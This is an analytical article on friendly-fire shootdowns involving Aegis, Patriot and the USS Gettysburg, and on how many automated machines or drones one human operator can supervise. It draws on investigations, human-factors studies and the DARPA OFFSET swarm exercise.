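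Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested the two accounts against each other. She compared the recorded data in the unclassified version of Fogarty's report with witnesses' recollections from that report and a Senate hearing, using plots of altitude against time and against range, regression, and correlation. She concluded that the results supported Rogers, and that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought.

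This is suggestive but not conclusive. The witnesses gave their figures after the event, when they knew what they had shot down. If those figures fit a second aircraft, the number mix-up could have produced the reports, but that would not show which track any particular person was looking at. *Machine Failing* treats the mix-up as only one possibility. Another is that someone read the aircraft's range as its altitude, which would look like a steady descent because the range of an approaching aircraft falls steadily. *The Vicennes incident* (the misspelling is in the title), a later study of Fogarty's unclassified data, also considers the mix-up as one possible explanation, and warns that the open questions may never be fully answered. Cox presents the mix-up as fact.

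The reported speed supports the mix-up explanation, because reading range as altitude would explain a false descent but not a report of 450 knots instead of 360. But the mix-up cannot explain the whole error. The crew had already labelled the aircraft an F-14, because of the military IFF code, before Rogers asked about 4474. Anyone who looked up 4131 would also have seen a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. Stress or the gun battle may well explain why nobody did.

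The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. Aegis displayed altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems in the Vietnam War. He told *Machine Failing* that he had fought with his boss in the 1970s to add a rate-of-change indicator. This indicator would have helped a sailor who confused range with altitude. But a sailor who looked up 4474 would still have seen a descent, because the Navy jet was in fact descending. That sailor would have needed an alert that the number now belonged to another aircraft.

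### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator only on the loop. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considered Safeguard's level of automation reasonable for nuclear war but wrong for Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where misidentification is more likely. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step, so crews used the automatic mode against them in the 1991 Gulf War and in Iraq in 2003.

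On 23 March 2003 a Patriot radar detected a British Tornado returning from a mission, but the software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. To the Patriot crew, a missile appeared to be attacking them. A British inquiry, cited in *Machine Failing*, found that they had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the Patriot missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

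Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it, but caused no casualties.

Meanwhile, commanders had added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. About a week after the F-16 incident, radar interference created a false track that appeared on the screen as an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order removed the only thing preventing a launch, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile and homed in on it, and the pilot died. Hawley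 doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

Accounts of this second shootdown differ on what the software was tracking. The Army Research Laboratory's 2007 report, also by Hawley, describes the F/A-18 as misclassified as a ballistic missile, as if the software had detected the aircraft but labeled it wrongly. In his 2017 account, the software was following a missile that did not exist, and the F/A-18 was simply in the wrong place. If so, a correct IFF reply might not have saved the pilot, because the track that triggered the launch was not the aircraft's. *Machine Failing* partly connects the two accounts by explaining that such "ghost tracks" could appear when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The F/A-18's presence may therefore have helped to create the false missile track.

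### Why a good classifier gave bad warnings

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in about 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, which the board rounds to 4,000 to 1.

At that ratio, even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that the software recognises every enemy missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in 1,000. For every missile there are 4,000 friendly aircraft, so it produces one correct "hostile" label and four wrong ones:

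share of "hostile" labels that are wrong = (4,000 × 0.001) / (4,000 × 0.001 + 1) = 4/5

So the software could be right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft and all enemy missiles, and an operator who believed every "hostile" label would still be wrong four times out of five. The share also depends on how many missiles there are:

| Illustrative situation | Friendly aircraft | Enemy missiles | False alarms per 1,000 friendly aircraft | Wrong "hostile" labels | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong |
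|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio as in Iraq | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Same ratio, software ten times better | 4,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1% |

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks, as in the last row, but a poor match for Iraq. The same label would almost certainly be right in the last row and probably be wrong in the first, yet it would look identical on the screen. Operators in Iraq couldn't solve the problem by ignoring the labels, because one in five would be a real missile.

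Patriot's actual record was better than the first row, but still poor. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. But there were 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to only about one in 20,000. The rate per radar observation was much lower still, because many of the roughly 60 batteries could observe the same flight, and the board put the possible observations in the millions. These figures count only errors that ended in a launch, so the software presumably mislabelled aircraft more often.

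The usual way to catch a false label is to check it against other evidence. The board found that Mode IV, the military IFF system of the time, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other air defences were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone".

### Hawley's diagnosis, and the remedy

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports the answer, which placed most of the causes well before that minute. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

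The designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. According to Hawley, they gave little explicit attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, but upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and warnings about it were not included in crew training. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units came to value reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Crews practised fixed drills, and inexperienced people often held key posts. An Army board of inquiry called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The result was automation bias, but in Hawley's view the operators had mostly done what they were trained to do.

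The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement in and control over what a battery does, through new software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to repair Mode IV and set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. In an unclassified extract from its full report, which Hawley quotes, the board added that crews should train on confusing scenarios with surprises they haven't been briefed on.

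Giving people more control over firing can make a defence too slow to stop ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but Hawley points out that a missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that needed shooting down. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco argued in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that air defence had become too fast and complex to run without automation. They objected to using it without preparing people for their new role.

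By 2017 Hawley was more pessimistic. The Army had changed its chain of command for engagements and begun to teach crews how to question the system's classifications, but it had not made training much longer. He had also come to think it in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, because they are bad at watching for long periods and at keeping the broad awareness they need to step in well. He wrote that a badly trained crew makes such a system fully automatic in practice. If he is right, a second look helps only when the person taking it has evidence the software lacks and enough time to use it.

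### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Twenty-one years after the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the Navy ship Gettysburg fired on friendly aircraft while the ship's identification equipment was failing. The Gettysburg commanded the air defences of the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to the Navy investigation quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had rejoined the group three days before the incident and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen of 21 December 2024. The Houthis, the Yemeni force under attack, responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

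The ship's sources of information were unreliable that night. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Link 16 network was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The IFF equipment had been failing on and off during the deployment. Sometimes the screen kept showing old IFF data, newer replies did not appear, or the system failed to match replies to the tracks from the Navy's shared radar network. The crew had also reduced the main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble too.

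Two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown". Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch had just changed and the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

This gap in their knowledge changed what a missing reply meant. Suppose that working equipment gets a reply from 99 of every 100 friendly jets and from no enemy missiles. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply, so a missing reply is strong evidence of a missile. If a fault makes half of the friendly jets seem not to reply, a missing reply is only twice as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet. An operator can't tell these situations apart by looking at the symbol. Someone has to tell the operator, or the display has to show, that the equipment is faulty.

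The ship's crew concluded that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. In the early hours of 22 December local time, the ship fired a missile at each within about a minute. The first destroyed a Super Hornet just after its two crew members had ejected. They had watched the launch and at first thought the ship was aiming at a drone. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship was also tracking a third jet as a target but did not fire at it.

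By then, people elsewhere in the strike group had seen signs of the mistake. As the shooting began, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation, the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it could have protected the third. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) reports that the investigators also held that the group's admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The admiral would have had to understand the situation and act within about a minute.

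The investigators concluded that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the captain's situation awareness was low and his team could not help him regain it. They blamed the captain for the decision to fire, but also described equipment faults and weak training.

Navy accounts of the causes have since differed. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's December summary, lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge errors forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF fault. But TWZ reports that, on the day of the release, one Navy officer told reporters the same IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and another put spending on Aegis repairs since the incident at more than $55 million. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.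 Software repairs can restore missing IFF replies, but crews will also need to know when a fault returns.

### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

American forces lost more aircraft to friendly fire in 2026, during the conflict with Iran, but the official findings so far are brief. In March, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three F-15E fighters, as Schogol (2026) reported in *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible 'friendly fire' incident*. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) describes Congressional Research Service figures that also list the three jets as friendly-fire losses. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired on the jets, although the phrase "air defences" suggests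 missiles launched from the ground. Central Command declined to comment on the sources' claim.

On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. According to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). A full investigation continues. These official statements do not attribute either incident to automation, so they are not evidence that autonomous weapons failed.

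### Crew error or bad design?

The three documented cases went wrong at different points. On the Vincennes the recorded data were correct, but the crew attached an IFF code to the wrong track and probably followed a track number that now belonged to another aircraft. In Iraq the software produced the wrong label. On the Gettysburg the label "unknown" was reasonable because the ship was not receiving usable replies, but the crew did not know why the jets were unknown and treated them as hostile.

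The official verdicts on the two captains were nearly opposite, partly because the investigators used different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the little time he had. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly by that standard, because his ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing.

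The best evidence for crew error comes from people who did better with similar or worse equipment. Carlson correctly identified the airliner from a less capable ship, although he wasn't in a gun battle at the time. Other ships had the same IFF fault as the Gettysburg, so the fault can't by itself explain why its crew fired.

*Machine Failing* argues the opposite, that the main causes lay in how the military buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, engineers fix the requirements first and then design, build and test in sequence, so operators don't see the product until changing it is slow and expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements and then came back for one meeting of a few hours. Fogarty's 153-page report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

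Some of the evidence for this view dates from before the accidents, so hindsight could not have shaped it. US government auditors finished their interviews about Aegis testing four months before the Vincennes shot down the airliner. They found the tests unrealistic, partly because crews could work out roughly where and when a mock attack would come. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automated air defence. After the Patriot shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

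Three of the article's four cases are accidents, and the fourth is a success that used a different development method, so they show how bad procurement can lead to an accident but not how often it does. Crews presumably notice the problems in plenty of badly designed software before anyone is killed.

Bad design seems the better explanation for why each crew saw a wrong or unexplained label. On the Gettysburg, several people had the information to catch the problem, and failures of training and command deserve much of the blame. One Patriot crew had only about a minute, and the other had an order whose effect depended on a mode setting that the officer didn't know or had forgotten. More vigilance alone seems unlikely to have helped either Patriot crew.

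### What carries over to machine teams

Labels that change would be a more common problem in a machine team than they were on the Vincennes. Drones that bid for tasks can exchange targets from one second to the next, so an operator who asks about "drone 7's target" may get a correct answer about a different object from the one they had in mind. *Machine Failing* argues that Aegis should at least have alerted operators when a track number changed. Such alerts suit a ship on which few numbers change at once, but a large swarm could trigger them constantly. Letting the operator click on an object instead of naming a number avoids part of the problem, provided the software has not swapped that object's track with another's.

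A team can also raise more false alarms than a single drone. If each of 20 drones separately examines the same friendly vehicle, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of calling it hostile, the chance that at least one makes that error is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If one drone's label is enough to start an attack, the team is about 20 times as likely to make this mistake as a single drone. Requiring several drones to agree would help if their errors were independent. But drones with the same software and similar cameras may well make the same error, and 20 matching labels would look like strong confirmation.

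The officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shootdown meant "Bring your launchers to ready" as preparation, but because of a setting elsewhere it caused a launch. An operator who commands machines through high-level tactics could make the same mistake, for example by ordering a group of armed drones to move closer when some of them already have permission to attack whatever they find. The display would need to show what the order will allow the machines to do before the operator sends it.

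In two of the cases, people outside the crew saw that something was wrong. Carlson knew but stayed silent because he trusted the more advanced ship. In the Red Sea case, a lawyer noticed the friendly symbols and someone under fire called on the radio. When one uncrewed machine attacks another by mistake, nobody is aboard to radio a warning. The warning has to come from the machine's own software, or from a distant operator who may see only that a symbol has disappeared.

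## How much can one person follow, and how fast?

Suppose a radar detects an object 20 km away, flying straight at the defenders at 250 m/s, about the speed of an airliner. It will arrive in 80 seconds. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to launch and reach it, the operator has 60 seconds to identify the object and decide whether to fire. If ten objects arrive at once, the operator has an average of six seconds for each. The example is invented but not extreme. In 2003, one Patriot crew had about a minute to assess a single aircraft and made the wrong decision. Slower targets may not give the operator much more time if the radar detects them late. A small drone that flies at 100 km/h and is first detected at 2 km arrives in 72 seconds.

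Six seconds each is also the best case, possible only if the operator already understands the situation when the first object appears, loses no time switching between objects and never has to return to one. An operator who has spent three uneventful hours watching the machines probably won't have that understanding at the start.

### Coming back into the loop

People who monitor automation tend to be slower to notice and deal with a problem than people who have been doing the job themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop effect. It happens partly because attention drifts during long quiet periods, and partly because people who only watch have less reason to learn the details. An operator who decides where each drone goes next has to look up its position, battery and surroundings, and so remembers them. If software makes those decisions, the operator doesn't need these facts until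 taking over, and then needs them all at once.

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, but leave people the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. They expect the operator to take over in an emergency, but the automation has removed the routine practice that would prepare the operator to do so. More reliable automation does not solve this lack of practice, since an operator who steps in once a year has less practice than one who steps in every week. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person, no person can check those decisions as they happen. Bainbridge noted that operators of industrial plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

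The best measurements of this recovery come from self-driving cars that ask the driver to take over in situations the car can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one collection of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedals, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some individual drivers also take much longer than average, so a system designed around the average would give a fair number of people too little time.

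A driver can start turning the wheel without knowing what is around the car. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured that knowledge more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a top-down view and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Errors in the layout stopped shrinking at clip lengths of 7 to 12 seconds, but errors in relative speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds.

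Those participants were paying attention from the start. Tan and Zhang's *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness* describes an experiment in which 30 people instead played a game on their phones while a simulated car drove itself. The car warned them 6 to 60 seconds before a motorway exit. They pressed a key when they felt ready to take over, and the screen then froze while they answered questions about two nearby cars and their own car's speed and turn signals. Overall awareness improved with longer warnings and levelled off at 16 to 30 seconds.

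Most of that gain was in noticing things. People answered 60% of simple factual questions correctly with a 6-second warning and 88% with an 18-second warning. Their answers about what the other drivers intended, or what to do next, showed no such clear rise, and for most warnings longer than 16 seconds they were less accurate than the factual answers. These scores slightly overstate how well people did, because Tan and Zhang left out 35 trials in which people missed the exit.

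If an air defender needed as long as these drivers, much of the minute would go on catching up:

| Objects arriving together | Seconds for each if the operator is already following | If catching up takes 16 seconds | If catching up takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 44 | 30 |
| 5 | 12 | 8.8 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The comparison with driving is only rough. An air-defence operator could recover faster than a driver, because the operator has specialist training and should be watching the screen rather than playing a game, and a good display can show what has changed. But drivers have years of practice at reading a road, see the other cars directly, and usually only have to choose between braking and steering. The operator sees symbols that may be late, duplicated or wrongly labelled. Most importantly, the car alerts its driver when it is time to take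 over. An operator on the loop may get no such alert, because the software may not have detected its own mistake. The driving times therefore seem more likely to be too short than too long for an operator who has lost track of a machine team. Results from driving simulators can also differ substantially from results in real cars, as Liang and colleagues point out.

Keeping the operator involved is one possible remedy. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which operators looked for targets with several simulated vehicles. They did better when the automation proposed actions and waited for their consent than when they controlled the vehicles manually or when the automation acted unless they objected. That favours the human in the loop over the human on the loop, but each consent takes a few seconds, so the total time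 grows with the number of machines.

### How many machines?

The standard estimate of how many machines one person can handle is called fan-out. It uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to get it working acceptably again. While one machine is running unattended, the operator can attend to NT / IT others. Adding the machine itself gives

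fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can be left alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, fan-out is 90 / 15 + 1 = 7. A round of attention to all seven drones takes 7 × 15 = 105 seconds, and the first drone needs attention again 15 + 90 = 105 seconds after the round starts, so the operator has no spare time.

Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues pointed out that machines also wait. A drone may need help while the operator is busy with another one, or the operator may fail to notice that it needs help. They added a waiting time (WT) to each interaction:

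fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the formula gives 90 / 30 + 1 = 4, so the operator can handle three fewer drones than before, even though the drones and controls are the same. The formula fits best if the operator spends those 15 seconds working out what has happened to the drone. If the drone is just waiting its turn while the operator does other useful work, the formula overstates how much of the operator's time it takes.

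Both formulas assume that the machines need attention at regular intervals. Suppose instead that the times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions, as in textbook models of repair crews). With seven drones, a drone that needs help then waits an average of 24 seconds, or 30% of an 80-second engagement, before the operator turns to it, even though the operator is idle 19% of the time.

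The number of drones one person can handle also depends on what the person has to do. Porat and colleagues tested five military drone operators, all with at least four years' experience, in a simulated control room. At first, each operator monitored the technical condition of five drones by comparing readings with a paper checklist, and needed five minutes to check one drone. The researchers then marked abnormal readings and put all five drones on one screen. A check now took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. These times were the same with ten drones as with five. The researchers concluded that, with further changes to the display, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones. When the operator also had to manage each drone's mission and its camera or other equipment, the limit was three.

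The changes that helped operators notice faults faster did not help them find the causes. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average with the paper checklist and no less with the marked readings, whether the operator had five drones or ten. A fan-out of 15 in this sense means that one person can notice that something is wrong with one of 15 drones, but not necessarily identify the problem.

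### When the machines depend on each other

Adding a machine to a team usually affects the others, but the fan-out formulas treat machines as independent. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* describes how the vehicles of CCAST, one of the two OFFSET teams, blocked each other. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 m, so the team kept vehicles 5 m apart in a crowded launch area. Adding drones therefore left more of them in need of help, because a drone that could not find a clear path had to hover while it planned again, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

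If each extra drone in the example shortens every drone's neglect time by 5 seconds, five drones can each be left alone for 70 seconds, which allows a fan-out of 5.7. Six drones can each be left for 65 seconds, which allows a fan-out of only 5.3, so one operator can't handle all six. The limit drops from seven drones to five, although each interaction still takes 15 seconds.

Machines that share a network or software can also fail together. In the formulas, interactions are spread out over time, but a radio failure can make every drone need attention at once. A team that constantly redivides its work can also create more interactions. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Cummings and others with a decentralised network of unmanned vehicles, in which the planning software proposed new plans at three different rates. Frequent replanning could overload the operator and make the whole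 system perform worse. Slowing the machines down may therefore give a better result than letting them adapt as fast as they can, at least if a person has to review the changes.

But coordination can also raise the limit. In CCAST, a drone with a low battery could also call a replacement, so the operator did not have to arrange the swap. If one order sets a whole group to work, the interaction time per machine is very small. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that fan-out varies so widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour that a universal number is impractical.

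### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from the last OFFSET exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" All three worked on CCAST.

CCAST owned 183 small commercial vehicles (139 drones and 44 ground robots) and could add simulated ones that looked the same to the commander. Missions had up to three phases. In the first, the vehicles searched the outsides of buildings for printed codes that represented clues, civilians, bombs and enemies. The commander then used the clues to locate an important target, and finally sent vehicles to secure it. Some codes came with a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a vehicle, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it. The medic was either a fixed beacon or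 a person walking through the launch area.

Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since it began in 2017, and used the virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. They worked from a room without a view of the vehicles, while other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems. The researchers collected data on 12 of the team's 20 shifts. Because of rain, four of the 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

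"A hundred robots" could refer to either of two days. On 16 November the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, at most 30 of them simulated, but that was the total over a two-hour shift. On 17 November a commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated.

#### How the researchers estimated workload

Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software converted these signals into separate scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking work, then combined them with a score for visual work to give a total. A total of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less counted as having too little to do. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

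The estimates have several weaknesses, most of which Adams and colleagues acknowledge. They expected visual workload to be a main part of the commander's work, but an eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they used an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed at some point in every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values from a realistic range. The software was trained on data from people supervising one simulated aircraft in a laboratory. Stress appears to have raised the scores for physical work, which would exaggerate overload. The fixed visual score would hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. Each estimate also used 30 seconds of data, so a spike of five or ten seconds would partly average out. With ten objects and a minute to decide, the operator would have moved on to another object before the 30 seconds were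 up.

#### "Frequently", or 3% of the time?

The paper's summary says that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", but its introduction puts only 3.2% of the estimates in overload. (The paper's counts, 377 of 12,181, give 3.1%.) Both descriptions are fair because, at five seconds per estimate, the commanders spent only about 31 minutes out of 17 hours above the threshold, but those minutes were spread over eight of the 12 shifts. A later statement from Oregon State University, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, says more clearly that workload crossed the threshold "frequently, but just for a few minutes at a time".

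The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. That is short in a three-hour shift but long in a fast engagement, and it is more than three times the 80 seconds in the opening example. The 3% figure also averages busy periods with quiet ones. On 16 November, when important visitors came and the team launched everything it could, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

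The number of vehicles explains little of the difference between shifts:

| Shift in November 2021 | Vehicles available | Overload estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m., hotel | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 14th, morning | About 90 real, plus simulated | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16th, morning, visitors | 91 real, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17th, midday, high wind | Changed during the shift | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
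| 18th, afternoon, two commanders | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

The highest share came from a shift with 26 simulated vehicles in a hotel. The largest fleet produced no overload, but two commanders shared it and the researchers measured only one of them. Different people were also in charge on the 14th and the 16th. With so many differences between shifts, the table can't show the effect of adding vehicles, but it is evidence against the idea that workload simply rises with their number.

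#### What caused the overload

Much of it came from preparing orders, especially when the commander had to choose vehicles one by one. On 16 November the commander also began clearing blocked vehicles earlier than usual to get the swarm moving for the visitors, and each new wave of launches created more blockages.

Another cause of the overload the sensors recorded was probably the effort of regaining situation awareness. The highest workload estimate of that shift came while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. The longest overload, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to count how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

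Technical trouble caused the 4-minute overload on 17 November. The radio network kept failing, the team restarted the system with simulated vehicles, and orders still did not go through properly. Later in that shift the commander launched real drones in strong wind while the interface was not showing their positions. Some drones began to fall almost at once. Colleagues urged the commander to recall the drones, but the commander could not issue orders until the data returned. The recall began about six minutes after launch.

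#### What the exercise did not measure

The study measured workload and reported that the commanders completed their missions, but nobody paused a shift to ask a commander where the vehicles were, what they were doing or what they would do next. Workload and mission completion don't show how well the commanders understood the swarm. Workload can even fall when an operator gives up trying to follow what is happening.

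The commanders' own accounts suggest that their understanding sometimes lagged well behind. One said "we were flying blind," recalling that the position data was at times at least half a minute old and that they kept giving orders even though they knew the system's vehicle positions were inaccurate. After the shift with two commanders, one said that sharing had lowered the workload. The other found it higher, partly because it was hard to tell which of them had caused something near the boundary between their areas.

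The printed codes also made identification much easier than it would be in combat, because a camera either read a code or did not, and the software looked up what it meant. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors would make more mistakes or need to report a confidence level, and that either could add to the commander's work. Because the weather, the radio failures and the vehicles were mostly real, the result still shows that two experts could keep a large group of robots working through long missions. It provides little evidence about how an ordinary operator would do with a minute to notice that one robot has chosen the wrong target.

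### When the swarm changes size

In a fight, the number of machines changes as some crash, run out of power or join from elsewhere. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect the person watching. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying as a flock. One drone vanished after two to four seconds. At the end, participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

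The first experiment had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm's size either stayed the same or changed by two. The second experiment had 18 participants and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each result with results from clips in which the swarm was the same size but had not changed since the previous clip.

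Small changes in swarm size made little difference to accuracy but did affect workload ratings. After a small increase, people rated a swarm as demanding as when its size had stayed the same, or less so. After a small decrease, they rated it as demanding or more so, which Hunt and colleagues interpret as workload left over from the larger swarm. When the change was eight drones, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases, while the differences in workload ratings faded. The researchers suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset.

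A simpler explanation for the ratings may be that someone who has just pressed "5" tends to press "5" or something close to it again, whatever the next clip looks like. That habit alone would produce low ratings after small increases and high ones after small decreases, and it would weaken when a change was too big to ignore. The paper also reports no significance tests and calls the first experiment's results "modest but promising". Its suggestion that designers could use a large change to "shock" an operator out of leftover workload seems premature, especially because large increases made people less accurate.

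The drop in accuracy after large increases matters more for an air defender, who could see 20 objects appear where there had been four. But the study tested only what participants noticed, and they didn't have to give orders or explain anything. Software could easily report that a drone had vanished, as Hunt and colleagues say.

Other recent work is mostly about control. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm by moving their bodies. They finished 19.4% faster than with a conventional transmitter. Body control took more physical effort, but there was no detectable difference in total workload. In the opening example, faster steering would help with the 20 seconds for the response, but not with the 60 seconds for deciding.

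### Plays

The main way to reduce the work of commanding many machines is to give orders to groups. A play is a prepared group manoeuvre that the operator calls by name, as a quarterback does in American football. CCAST called its plays "tactics". In its building-search tactic, the commander picks a building, adjusts the settings if necessary and sends the order. The software then finds four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof, and each drone plans its own route. To search ten buildings, the commander gives ten orders instead of directing 50 drones.

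Fan-out now depends on the interaction time for each play instead of each machine. If a play takes 15 seconds to set up and then runs for 90 seconds, one person can keep seven plays going. With five drones in each play, that is 35 drones.

In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams said the commanders' workload spiked while they were preparing a play and dropped significantly once they had sent it. Starting a mission plan that the team had written beforehand, containing many plays, hardly changed their workload. This fits the data from the exercise, but nobody ran the same missions without plays for comparison. One commander also pointed out that the interface had no real way to change a plan when new threats appeared. The commanders had to respond with separate orders, and preparing those raised their workload.

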